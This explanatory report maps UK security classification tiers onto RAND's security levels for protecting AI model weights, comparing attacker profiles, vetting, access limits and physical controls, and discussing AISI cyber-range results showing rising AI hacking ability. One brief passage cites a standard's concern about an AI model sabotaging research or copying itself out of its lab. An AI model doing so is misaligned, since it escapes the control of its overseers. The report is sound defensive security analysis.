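# UK security classification tiers and the RAND security levels for AI model weights

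## The UK tiers, the RAND levels and how they can be compared

The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024), or GSCP, sorts UK government information into three classifications, or tiers: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. For each tier, it describes the attackers to expect and sets minimum protections. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, sets out a separate scheme that covers only the weights of advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The scheme has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the level below.

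An official who has to store model weights needs to know roughly which UK tier corresponds to which RAND level, as does anyone judging a lab's claim that it protects its models as if they were SECRET. The hardest question, at the top of both scales, is which tier, if any, would withstand the best-resourced state attackers.

### Model weights and theft

Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. According to RAND in 2024, the weights of the most capable models take up terabytes. Nearly all of a model's cost goes into producing them, through data, algorithmic improvements and above all computing. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).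 He also needs the architecture, the structure of the network before training, which he may be able to infer from the weights. These prices are two years old, but they show how much more it costs to make a model than to run a stolen one.

Many developers keep their models closed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines closed models as those that users can reach only through controlled interfaces. The developer can then refuse a request, watch for abuse or suspend an account, but it can do none of this with a copy that runs on somebody else's machines. It also cannot disable that copy the way it could change a stolen password, and whoever holds the copy can duplicate it at will. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing the leak of Meta's language model in 2023 and another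 that the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024.

So the protection has to take effect before the theft. For the same reason, RAND leaves out models whose developers have already published the weights. The Cabinet Office likewise considers extra controls on freely available information disproportionate.

### The Government Security Classifications Policy

According to a notice reproduced on the website beSpacific, the Cabinet Office published the present three-tier scheme in October 2013 to replace an older system of protective markings, and the scheme took effect on 2 April 2014. It was reissued on 30 June 2023. The UK government's *PPN 012* (2025), a note to public buyers, says the reissue filled gaps and caught up with new working practices since the last major update in 2013. Suppliers had twelve months to adjust.

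A second version appeared on 5 August 2024. The Cabinet Office lists changes to personal data, old markings, public records, one handling instruction and two descriptors (labels for particular kinds of sensitive information). The list does not mention the tier definitions or the attackers associated with them. The 2024 text is very probably still in force, as no later revision has been found. In March 2026, the landing page of the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications* still gave August 2024 as the last update. The procurement note of February 2025 only introduced new legal terms for public purchasing. Registers of Scotland's *Information classification policy*, approved in August 2026, still requires its staff to follow the GSCP.

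The GSCP is an administrative scheme and, in the Cabinet Office's words, "not a statutory scheme". Criminal liability comes from other laws, chiefly the Official Secrets Act 1989, and most of the offences in that Act depend on whether a disclosure did damage. Government bodies apply the scheme to the private sector through contracts.

The creator of a piece of government information chooses its tier by judging how much harm a compromise would do and which attackers are likely to target it. The Cabinet Office capitalises the "AND" between these two criteria, and on this wording harm alone does not determine the tier. The case for SECRET is therefore weaker if losing a dataset would be serious but no capable attacker is likely to want it. Most information is OFFICIAL, which is also the default. The UK government's *Guidance 1.7* (2024), a set of answers to common questions, treats all government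 work as OFFICIAL unless its creator has classified it higher, even if the document is unmarked. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a marking for the more sensitive material within OFFICIAL, though outsiders often mistake it for a fourth tier. It adds handling rules but does not change which attackers are expected.

Each tier has two lists of minimum measures. One covers user behaviour, such as how to print, carry, email or destroy a document, and the other sets out technical, physical and personnel controls for security teams. Both lists are cumulative, so a system for SECRET has to meet the OFFICIAL baseline as well as the measures added at SECRET. Organisations may go above a baseline but not below it, with a narrow exception at TOP SECRET. The UK government's *Guidance 1.3* (2024) allows an organisation to fall short on a particular TOP SECRET measure if its other measures make up for the gap and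 the Government Chief Security Officer formally agrees.

The UK government's *Guidance 1.5 Considerations for Security Advisors* states that nobody can assume information held at one tier is safe from the attackers associated with a higher one. This consequence of the cumulative design matters for weights, because a lab that runs an excellent OFFICIAL system has shown that it can handle the OFFICIAL threat but still needs separate evidence that the system would survive the SECRET threat.

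### How RAND built its levels

RAND developed its scheme from interviews, a review of published attacks and several rounds of expert scoring. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 people according to their methods chapter, or 31 according to their conclusion. Of the 32, six worked on information security in national security agencies, six were prominent figures in the security industry, and 14 were senior staff at leading AI companies, including eight in security. The other six were four independent AI experts with experience inside such companies and two specialists in insider threats.

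The RAND team first sorted attacking operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which run from amateurs to the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Money, skill, staff, infrastructure and prior access vary separately in practice, but RAND deliberately combined them into one scale. Each category has all the abilities of those below it.

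RAND then listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Many have little to do with hacking in the usual sense, such as bribery, planting a job candidate, tampering with a supplier's equipment and an armed break-in. The team included a method if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several of them testified to real cases that had never become public. The last criterion matters for the upper levels because outsiders cannot examine some of the evidence for what states can do.

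The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is the rough likelihood that a single operation by that category of attacker could use the method successfully against an average technology company with only the most common protections. For methods meant to defeat a particular defence, the experts assumed that the defence was in place. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily reaching them. RAND describes the published numbers as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of single scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

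The team then used the scores to help decide where each protective measure belongs. A defence against a given method goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on it. For example, if the experts gave a method a 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, and a 3 for OC4, the defence against it would first appear in SL4. Eight of the 38 methods are out of reach for the three weaker categories but feasible for OC4 or OC5, and a company that worries only about criminals may never have thought about them. The team then adjusted the lists with the experts to allow for measures that depend on one another and for the need for several defences in case one fails. RAND acknowledges that this stage followed no strict formula.

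All of this is structured expert judgement, and it is less reliable at the higher levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed over details of SL3. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Any match between a UK tier and SL4 or SL5 is therefore open to the same dispute.

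The scores also describe feasibility in 2024. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the length of the tasks models can complete on their own in its narrow set of cyber tests had been doubling every few months. A method that experts thought was beyond an amateur or a criminal group in 2024 may be less far out of reach now. This affects digital methods more than physical ones, and is a reason to lean towards the stricter reading wherever a match is close.

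### Outcomes and lists of measures

RAND defines each level by an outcome. An SL3 system, for example, can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Each level also has a benchmark, which is a list of concrete measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for that outcome. The SL3 benchmark includes sweeps for unauthorised devices, an insider threat programme and an interface that makes the weights hard to copy.

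A lab could adopt the whole SL3 list and still lose its weights through a forgotten second copy on a poorly guarded server. Another lab might reach SL3 by somewhat different means. RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A lab that falls well short of a benchmark across the board has probably not reached the level, but meeting the benchmark is only a good start on showing that a lab has reached it.

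The GSCP makes much the same division as RAND, though it doesn't use the terms "definition" and "benchmark". Its threat profile describes the attackers that a tier must face and corresponds to RAND's definition, while its baseline of controls corresponds to the benchmark. A fair comparison therefore compares the attackers in one scheme with those in the other, and does the same for the security measures. The TOP SECRET threat profile includes hostile states, but that does not mean a TOP SECRET system has every defence on RAND's SL5 list.

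The other half of the UK test is the harm that a compromise would do, and RAND's scale has no counterpart to it. RAND describes the security needed to stop a given attacker but doesn't specify which level a particular model needs. It does expect companies to choose security in proportion to the risk from the model, and it wrote the levels partly with the companies' own safety policies in mind. Anyone choosing a UK tier for actual weights therefore has to consider harm as well as the RAND level.

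This more or less fixes the order of work:

1. Match the attackers, since both schemes rest on them.
2. Compare the controls on people, buildings, copies, networks and computers, because two schemes can name the same enemy and ask for very different defences.
3. Test the match separately at the top, where the experts disagree most and where RAND, in 2024, judged SL5 to be out of reach for the time being.
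4. Choose a tier for the weights in question, from the harm and the likely attackers together.
5. Check that the system which holds them delivers what the tier promises.

### The lack of an official mapping, and two limits

No UK body or independent researcher appears to have published a table that matches the tiers to the levels. Such a table would most likely come from the joint research programme on secure AI infrastructure that the UK's technology department runs with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. The programme's call for evidence, the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), lists theft of weights as a main concern and asks how to evaluate and compare defences, but it mentions neither the GSCP tiers nor the RAND levels. No title in AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 announces a mapping, though a post of 12 October on technical best practice for AI developers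 is related.

Other related work does not match the UK tiers to the RAND levels. Hurel and her co-authors, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, plot six kinds of access for outside evaluators against seven kinds of security risk. The trade body techUK (2026) relates the UK tiers to cloud hosting, with commercial cloud for most OFFICIAL work and restricted, often government-run environments for SECRET and TOP SECRET. A later RAND report extends the five-level approach to the know-how behind AI models. The closest link is a line in the SL5 benchmark that calls for protection equivalent to that for US Top Secret / Sensitive Compartmented Information, which is not a UK tier. Any match between the two schemes is therefore an interpretation of the texts and has no official authority.

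The scope of the GSCP limits such a match. The policy covers information that people create, process or move in their work for the UK government, including under contract. By default, it does not cover weights that a private lab trains for its own business, however dangerous the model, and the lab has no duty to give them a tier. The Cabinet Office applies the policy equally to assets that others entrust to the government, so it would seem to cover weights that a lab gave to a government department for testing. For weights outside the policy's scope, a tier can serve only as a point of comparison, and government bodies may not have endorsed a lab's description of its own security as SECRET.

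Secrecy also limits the comparison at the top tier, which is of most interest. *Guidance 1.3* refers to further physical, personnel and technical guidance for TOP SECRET, which the UK government holds "at a higher classification" and which users have to request through their security teams. An outsider can compare RAND's SL5 list only with the public baseline, which probably understates what a TOP SECRET site does in practice. If RAND lists a measure that the public UK text lacks, the classified guidance may still include it, so its absence from the public text is weak evidence that TOP SECRET sites do without it.

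## Matching the attackers that each tier and level is meant to stop

### RAND's five categories of attack

RAND classifies attacking operations, not the countries or groups behind them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines each operational capacity (OC) category by comparing an operation with a human team that has a certain amount of time and money.

| Category | Comparable team | Time | Budget | Advantages at the start | Typical examples |
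|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access | Famous criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
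| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including spying and physical operations | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups; many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure, and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

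The figures are rough ceilings. The category names are only illustrative, and the definition takes precedence if the two conflict. The categories mark points on a continuous scale. Thirty people with $3 million would fall between OC3 and OC4, and a careful defender would prepare for OC4.

Each budget covers only one operation. A state that already owns hacking tools and listening posts pays little extra to attack one more company, so $10 million understates the resources behind an OC4 operation. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. Leading states use OC4 operations for routine work and reserve OC5 operations for their top priorities. RAND estimates that these states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

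These definitions are still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints them unchanged. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from leading labs, uses the OC5 figures to define the threat to plan for.

### How much each level promises

Each security level is meant to stop the attacker category with the same number. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateur attempts, an SL2 system most professional opportunistic efforts, an SL3 system crime syndicates or insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. This is a weaker standard, because it requires only a claim that a reasonable expert would not dismiss, rather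 than a prediction that the system will usually hold against its attackers.

A system that is "likely" to stop an attack can still be breached. Suppose that an SL4 system stops nine out of ten OC4 operations and that five independent operations target it over some years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Nevo and colleagues likewise note, when discussing their feasibility scores, that the chance of a successful attack rises with the number of attempts.

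The RAND report mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. A lab would have a much harder task if its own country's intelligence services used state power against domestic companies. The UK profiles describe threats to the government's own information, so they similarly don't treat the government as the attacker.

### OFFICIAL and opportunist attacks

The GSCP names kinds of attacker and describes them with words such as "capable" and "sophisticated", but it gives no team sizes or budgets. Matching its tiers to the RAND levels therefore depends on a close reading of its wording.

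The Cabinet Office lists the threats to OFFICIAL information as staff who pose an insider risk, hacktivists, pressure groups, leaks to the media, competent hackers, criminals and state actors. The tier is not meant to guarantee protection against all of these, which would require SL4 or above. The Cabinet Office accepts that foreign intelligence services may use advanced capabilities against OFFICIAL information and that the government may have chosen not to pay for controls that would assure protection against them. It calls this "proportionate rather than guaranteed protection". OFFICIAL systems should stop attackers who use well-known techniques and try to detect those who use advanced ones.

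The UK government's *Guidance 1.5* compares the threat to OFFICIAL information with the one a large UK private company faces, and it limits the criminals covered to "the majority of" criminal individuals and groups. Electronic information at this tier should be protected against "automated or opportunist attack". That is very close to RAND's description of SL2, which covers professional opportunists who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.

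SL1 looks too low for OFFICIAL, because an OC1 attacker has limited skill and a few days, while the GSCP expects competent hackers. SL3 looks too high, because OC3 includes the most famous criminal hacker groups, which are the most likely to be in the minority of criminals that *Guidance 1.5* leaves out. The UK government also says that the controls at OFFICIAL make illegal access very difficult, slow and expensive, which would deter somebody with $10,000 more than a syndicate with $1 million.

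### SECRET and capable states

The SECRET profile covers sophisticated, well-resourced and determined attackers. The Cabinet Office names capable states, state-sponsored cybercrime groups, some serious organised criminals and insiders, and it expects attacks tailored to the target. The UK government adds that attackers may reach the target through vulnerable suppliers.

Tailored attacks and supplier attacks do not by themselves point to SL4, because a crime syndicate (OC3) can manage both fairly often, at least against a company with ordinary defences. RAND scores an attacker's chance of success from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Finding and using a previously unknown software flaw, known as a zero-day, scores 4 for OC3 and 5 for OC4, as does an attack through the services and equipment that a victim uses.

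The mention of capable states is the better evidence for SL4. RAND's examples of OC3 include no state operations, whereas OC4 covers many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups, so a tier that must defend against capable states aims higher than SL3.

*Guidance 1.5* then qualifies this promise. SECRET does not assure protection against "very sophisticated, persistent and blended" attacks by the strongest and most determined organisations, such as a highly competent state. Risk owners must accept that motivated threat sources can succeed. That last remark could refer only to the most capable organisations or to every threat source in the SECRET profile. If it refers only to the most capable, SECRET does not assure protection against OC5 but otherwise stays near SL4. The broader reading would make SECRET a much weaker promise, perhaps little better than SL3 in practice.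 The narrow reading seems more natural, since the remark directly follows the sentence about the most capable organisations, but the text allows both.

The UK text separates capable states from highly competent ones, while RAND separates a state's routine operations from its top priorities. Suppose a leading state spends a year and $10 million on one target, using 100 hackers, spies and break-in specialists. RAND counts this as a standard OC4 operation, which an SL4 system should likely stop. A SECRET system gives no such assurance against a very sophisticated, persistent and blended attack, and a year of mixed human, physical and technical work might well count as one. SL4 is therefore the nearest level to what SECRET aims at, but SECRET probably offers slightly less protection against the strongest states.

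### TOP SECRET and the priorities of hostile states

At TOP SECRET, the Cabinet Office assumes that advanced hostile states will prioritise the information and commit significant technical, financial and human resources over extended periods. Their attacks may combine human sources with technical means. This threat resembles RAND's OC5 in that the attackers prioritise the target, sustain their effort for a long time, and do not rely on hacking alone.

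The last of these is weaker evidence than it looks, because OC4 teams also include spies. RAND's experts scored planting a job candidate at 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. A mixed attack therefore rules out SL3 as the match but leaves both SL4 and SL5. From OC4 to OC5, the scores for an armed break-in and for digitally reaching a network with no outside connection both rise from 2 to 4. *Guidance 1.5* has a comparable step in its physical security outcomes. SECRET sites should detect and resist forced or surreptitious attack, while TOP SECRET sites need robust measures against attack that is sustained and sophisticated, or violent.

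"Significant" resources over "extended periods" could describe OC4's $10 million and one year as easily as OC5's $1 billion and several years. The word "prioritise" suggests OC5, though not conclusively. The UK surely holds TOP SECRET information in more places than a handful of top-priority operations could reach, so most TOP SECRET systems will probably face OC4 operations most of the time. Under the profile, defenders should still assume that their system is one of the priorities.

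The Cabinet Office's definition of TOP SECRET also sounds firmer than RAND's wording for SL5. Under that definition, TOP SECRET information requires "extremely high assurance of protection from all threats", but this does not show that any site meets the requirement. *Guidance 1.5* also reminds risk owners that no activity is entirely free from risk, even in this tier. Neither the Cabinet Office nor RAND promises that a defender will beat top state attackers every time.

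### A provisional match

This table compares the profiles with the levels. "In aim" means that the tier and the level are meant to stop similar attackers. It does not mean that the UK controls are strong enough to stop them.

| RAND level | Nearest UK tier | Main reason | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Below OFFICIAL | OFFICIAL expects competent hackers, not only amateurs | The UK has no lower tier |
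| SL2 | OFFICIAL | Both are mainly about opportunist attacks | OFFICIAL expects insiders and SL2 does not |
| SL3 | Between OFFICIAL and SECRET | The UK profiles divide organised crime between the two tiers | Insiders appear on both sides of the gap |
| SL4 | SECRET, in aim | Capable states and tailored attacks | SECRET gives no assurance against the strongest states at their best |
| SL5 | TOP SECRET, in aim | Hostile states that give the target priority for a long time | The UK text has no figures, so OC4 would also fit much of it |

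Matching SECRET with SL4 and TOP SECRET with SL5, as the table does, reflects what the UK tiers are for better than matching each one level lower. Capable states come first in SECRET's own list of attackers, whereas SL3 is not about states. Hostile states are also assumed to give TOP SECRET targets priority. There is still some support for the lower matches, which would leave no UK tier at SL5: the exception in *Guidance 1.5* supports SL3 for SECRET, and the small number of OC5 operations supports SL4 for TOP SECRET. The lower matches may be safer for someone who has to decide how far to rely on a tier and knows nothing else about the site.

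### Insiders

The GSCP includes some form of insider threat at every tier. Its OFFICIAL and SECRET profiles list staff who pose an insider risk, while its TOP SECRET profile refers to human sources, which would include an employee working for a foreign state.

RAND first includes insiders at OC3, where it groups them with crime syndicates because robust protection against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. A senior researcher with a grudge has far less money than a syndicate but may already have access to sensitive systems. Nevo and colleagues note that the threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

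Although OFFICIAL is paired with SL2, a lab with good SL2 defences against outsiders could still lack proper protection against the staff risk in the OFFICIAL profile. That profile includes insiders because the government expects the threat, but OFFICIAL offers only proportionate protection against it. Their inclusion therefore does not show that an OFFICIAL system reaches SL3.

RAND's scores also suggest that "insider" is too broad a term for a precise match. An employee who leaks in anger, one who takes a bribe and one who joined on behalf of a foreign service are all insiders, but they belong to different categories of operation. The score for bribery rises from 1 for OC2 to 4 for OC3, so a syndicate may well be able to bribe an employee when a lone hacker cannot. Planting a candidate in a job becomes realistic only with the resources of OC4, as the scores above show.

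Thiergart and colleagues add a distinct kind of insider threat, an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab. They expect many defences against states to help against it, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it. The GSCP names only staff as insiders, and RAND's OC3 describes human insiders, so a lab learns very little about this risk from matching the two.

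### Five levels and three tiers

Because of the gap at SL3, the right way to use the table depends on the direction of conversion. For a department that needs protection against crime syndicates, SECRET is the cautious choice because it is the first tier whose aim covers all of OC3, although it may bring in more than the department needs. A lab at SL3 that described itself as SECRET would be claiming protection against states, which SL3 does not offer. It should say OFFICIAL with extra protection or, better, just SL3.

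OFFICIAL also covers a very wide range of information and systems. The UK government advises organisations to identify information at the higher end of the tier, such as information that could threaten life if leaked, and to consider additional measures for it. The security of two OFFICIAL systems may therefore differ by a full RAND level or more. The table describes the attackers that the tier as a whole is meant to stop, and a particular system may do better or worse.

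Labs may also protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at SL4 but its algorithmic know-how only at the second level of their parallel scale, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. So finding the tier that matches a lab's weight security doesn't show which tier would suit the rest of the organisation.

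### How AI changes what an attacker can do

RAND classifies an operation by comparing it with a human team. If a hobbyist has an AI model that does the work of several professionals, his operation belongs in OC2 or OC3, even if he spent only a few hundred dollars. The examples in the OC table then go out of date, because people RAND listed as amateurs can mount stronger operations. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly help less-resourced adversaries.

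The 2024 report allowed for some of this by marking seven methods of attack as likely to change very rapidly. These were social engineering (tricking people into giving access), password cracking and five methods specific to AI systems. It did not mark the discovery of software flaws in general, but by late 2026 models were performing far better on tests of hacking skills.

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. The network was weakly defended, with no active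 defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, where the earlier version had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three of ten. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Both new models beat that trend. The exact pace is uncertain because the estimate relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more, but capability is clearly increasing.

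The newest result, from 1 December 2026, is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It reports on a much harder range, in which the designers had not deliberately included a way to succeed.

The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separately administered Windows environments with single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic and protective software on the machines. AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models started with a network connection but no passwords for the Windows domains, and had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator in the research environment.

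Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it. The fastest run took five hours. According to Help Net Security, the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra also solved every run it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, rather than only applying known recipes.

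The median run cost $168, about a sixth of the OC1 budget, and took less than a day. Even so, not every amateur could carry out such an attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions, so an attacker would need to get round them or obtain an unrestricted model, for example by stealing the weights of a capable one.

The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. The range had no security team, and AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but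 adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The pairing of OFFICIAL with SL2 is the most vulnerable to this change. OFFICIAL is meant to stop well-known techniques, on the assumption that most of its attackers use them. If hacktivists and lone hackers can cheaply get a model to work out an attack for one particular network, they start to resemble the attackers in the SECRET profile. More of the attackers on OFFICIAL's list can then mount an OC3 operation, and SL2 is no longer enough to stop them.

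SECRET and SL4 are less exposed, though not safe. The models in Zero Energy started with a network connection, which an attacker targeting a SECRET network would first have to gain, and nobody has published a comparable test against an isolated network with an active security team. TOP SECRET and SL5 probably change least for now, because much of an OC5 operation consists of recruiting people, entering buildings and using access that took decades to build. OC5 is also the only category that RAND ties to the public state of the art, so the technical ability it requires rises as public knowledge advances.

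AISI reports that defenders have also made significant advances in finding software flaws with recent models. If they repair those flaws quickly enough, some of the attackers' gain disappears. It is unclear which side benefits more overall, but Engadget reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Both RAND's feasibility scores and the current GSCP text date from 2024, so anyone who uses the table for a real system should check it against a current threat assessment, starting with the OFFICIAL row.

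## Comparing the controls on staff, buildings and copies

On staff and buildings, the UK rules are most detailed about who may access information and how people store, carry and destroy it. RAND focuses more on what authorised people can do once they have access, because an employee can copy a file of weights without removing the original.

Most of the UK measures come from the controls table in *Guidance 1.5*, and the guides for each tier add detail. The UK government's *Guidance 1.2*, on work at SECRET, allows the same formally agreed exceptions as the TOP SECRET guide.

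### Vetting

Each UK tier has its own staff check, which the UK government's *National security vetting* describes.

| Check | Access it allows | What it examines | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | OFFICIAL; SECRET only exceptionally, under supervision | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | None stated |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular, uncontrolled access to SECRET; occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET | BPSS checks, a security questionnaire, employer's records, all convictions, credit history, Security Service (MI5) records | Within 10 years, or 7 for some contractors |
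| Developed Vetting (DV) | Frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET | SC checks, a full review of personal finances, a detailed interview, interviews with referees | Within 7 years |

Unspent convictions are those that a person must still disclose to an ordinary employer. The employer carries out the BPSS, which is not a formal clearance. Every new DV applicant has an interview, but SC applicants have one only in exceptional cases, when the records leave a concern unresolved. Certain posts require an enhanced form of SC, which adds an interview and a closer look at finances.

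SC and DV also cover people who do not handle the material but could directly or indirectly cause the same damage. For weights, this would presumably include storage server administrators and the engineers who maintain the access controls.

The SL1 and SL2 benchmarks include security training, and SL2 adds mock phishing attacks, but neither lists background checks. OFFICIAL is stricter than SL2 on this point, since anyone with access to government assets needs the BPSS. RAND introduces background checks for all employees at SL3, as part of an insider threat programme. Staff with access to the weights or to sensitive systems also go through "extensive screening every six months", whereas an SC clearance can run for ten years before formal review.

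The ten years are a maximum, and whoever owns the risk can review a clearance at any time. The UK checks are also more specific, as the SL3 benchmark does not specify what the six-monthly screening should examine, though it refers to American guidance on insider threats. Frequent screening is better at catching a new debt or grievance, while DV is more likely to reveal something an applicant has hidden for years. Neither catches everything, so the SL3 programme also trains staff to report odd behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

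SL4's insider programme applies measures like those the US government requires for classified data to everyone with access to the lab's internal network or code. People with direct access to the weights face a stricter programme modelled on the one for American nuclear weapons staff, with some monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. SL4 also includes occasional integrity tests of employees. RAND says it is unclear how well such tests predict behaviour, but that some forms have deterred misconduct. The UK controls table includes no such tests.

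A private lab would struggle to copy the UK system in full. The departmental authority responsible for a post decides what vetting the post needs, so a lab with no government work probably cannot put its staff through SC or DV. It can interview referees and examine finances, but it has no access to MI5's records. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff sensitivity for labs that want to reach SL5, with vetting that rises to interviews with the employee and referees. They call this the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearance, and leave open whether it would be enough without the government's involvement.

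### Pressure on staff and owners

A spy service can also threaten an employee who passed every check. At SL5, the lab gives physical protection and counterintelligence support to senior officials and everyone with access to sensitive materials. DV examines a person's finances, which may show whether they are open to a bribe, but the UK controls table lists no measures to protect staff from threats.

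The RAND scheme introduces bodyguards only at SL5, which is surprisingly late. The experts scored extortion at 1 for OC2 but 4 for OC3, so a crime syndicate would often succeed with it. By the scheme's usual rule, a defence against extortion belongs in SL3. At that level, though, the lab relies mainly on limiting what one coerced employee could hand over. Bodyguards for dozens of researchers would also be expensive, which may be another reason for the delay.

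An attacker can also put pressure on the organisation itself. RAND gives the example of an investor who promotes a partnership with another institution, which then gets legitimate access to the lab's systems. Such attacks score 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, and SL4 includes thorough vetting of investors and others with influence. The UK controls table covers individuals and documents but not an organisation's ownership, so a department that gives weights to a contractor would have to check the contractor's ownership separately.

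### How many people should have access

At OFFICIAL, need-to-know applies to sensitive assets. From SECRET upwards, organisations must always enforce it. The UK doesn't limit the number of people with access in either case, so 500 people may see a SECRET file if they all need to.

The SL2 benchmark is similar and allows access for the whole relevant development team. SL3 allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a system that limits what they can extract, at most 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 to make copies. Permissions expire unless someone renews them.

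The experts disagreed sharply about these numbers. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless a lab cuts access aggressively, for instance to the low tens of people. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that labs can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity by using software that makes the weights hard to copy, so that researchers can use a model without being able to take its weights.

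To see why this matters, suppose each person with access independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of agreeing to steal the weights. The figure is invented, but the comparison does not depend much on it.

| People with access | Chance of theft in a year if one person can act alone | Chance if two must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 2% | About 0.02% |
| 100 | About 9.5% | About 0.5% |

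So 100 people who need an accomplice are a smaller risk than 20 who can act alone. Real thefts aren't independent, because a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee may well try to recruit a second, or use the first to break into a colleague's account. Even so, the case for keeping numbers very low looks strongest for people who can copy the weights alone and much weaker for those who can only run the model.

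From SL3 upwards, RAND requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights. At SL5, nobody may interact with the system without another trusted, authorised person present. This is stricter on everyday access than the public UK baseline, which requires a second person when staff carry TOP SECRET documents between sites or destroy them, but allows a DV-cleared official to read one alone.

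### Buildings, movement and disposal

The physical rows of the UK table mostly concern objects that a person can pick up.

| Control | OFFICIAL | SECRET adds | TOP SECRET adds | Related RAND measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | One barrier or a lock | Several layers of defence, approved security furniture, separation within shared cabinets | Robust control of movements, and a record that accounts for every item | SL2: guarded data centres; SL3: two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route in; SL5: several armed guards |
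| Carrying by hand | A single cover | SC-cleared carrier, tamper-evident container, management approval | Two DV-cleared escorts, approval by senior management | SL5: several approvals for anything that leaves the isolated network |
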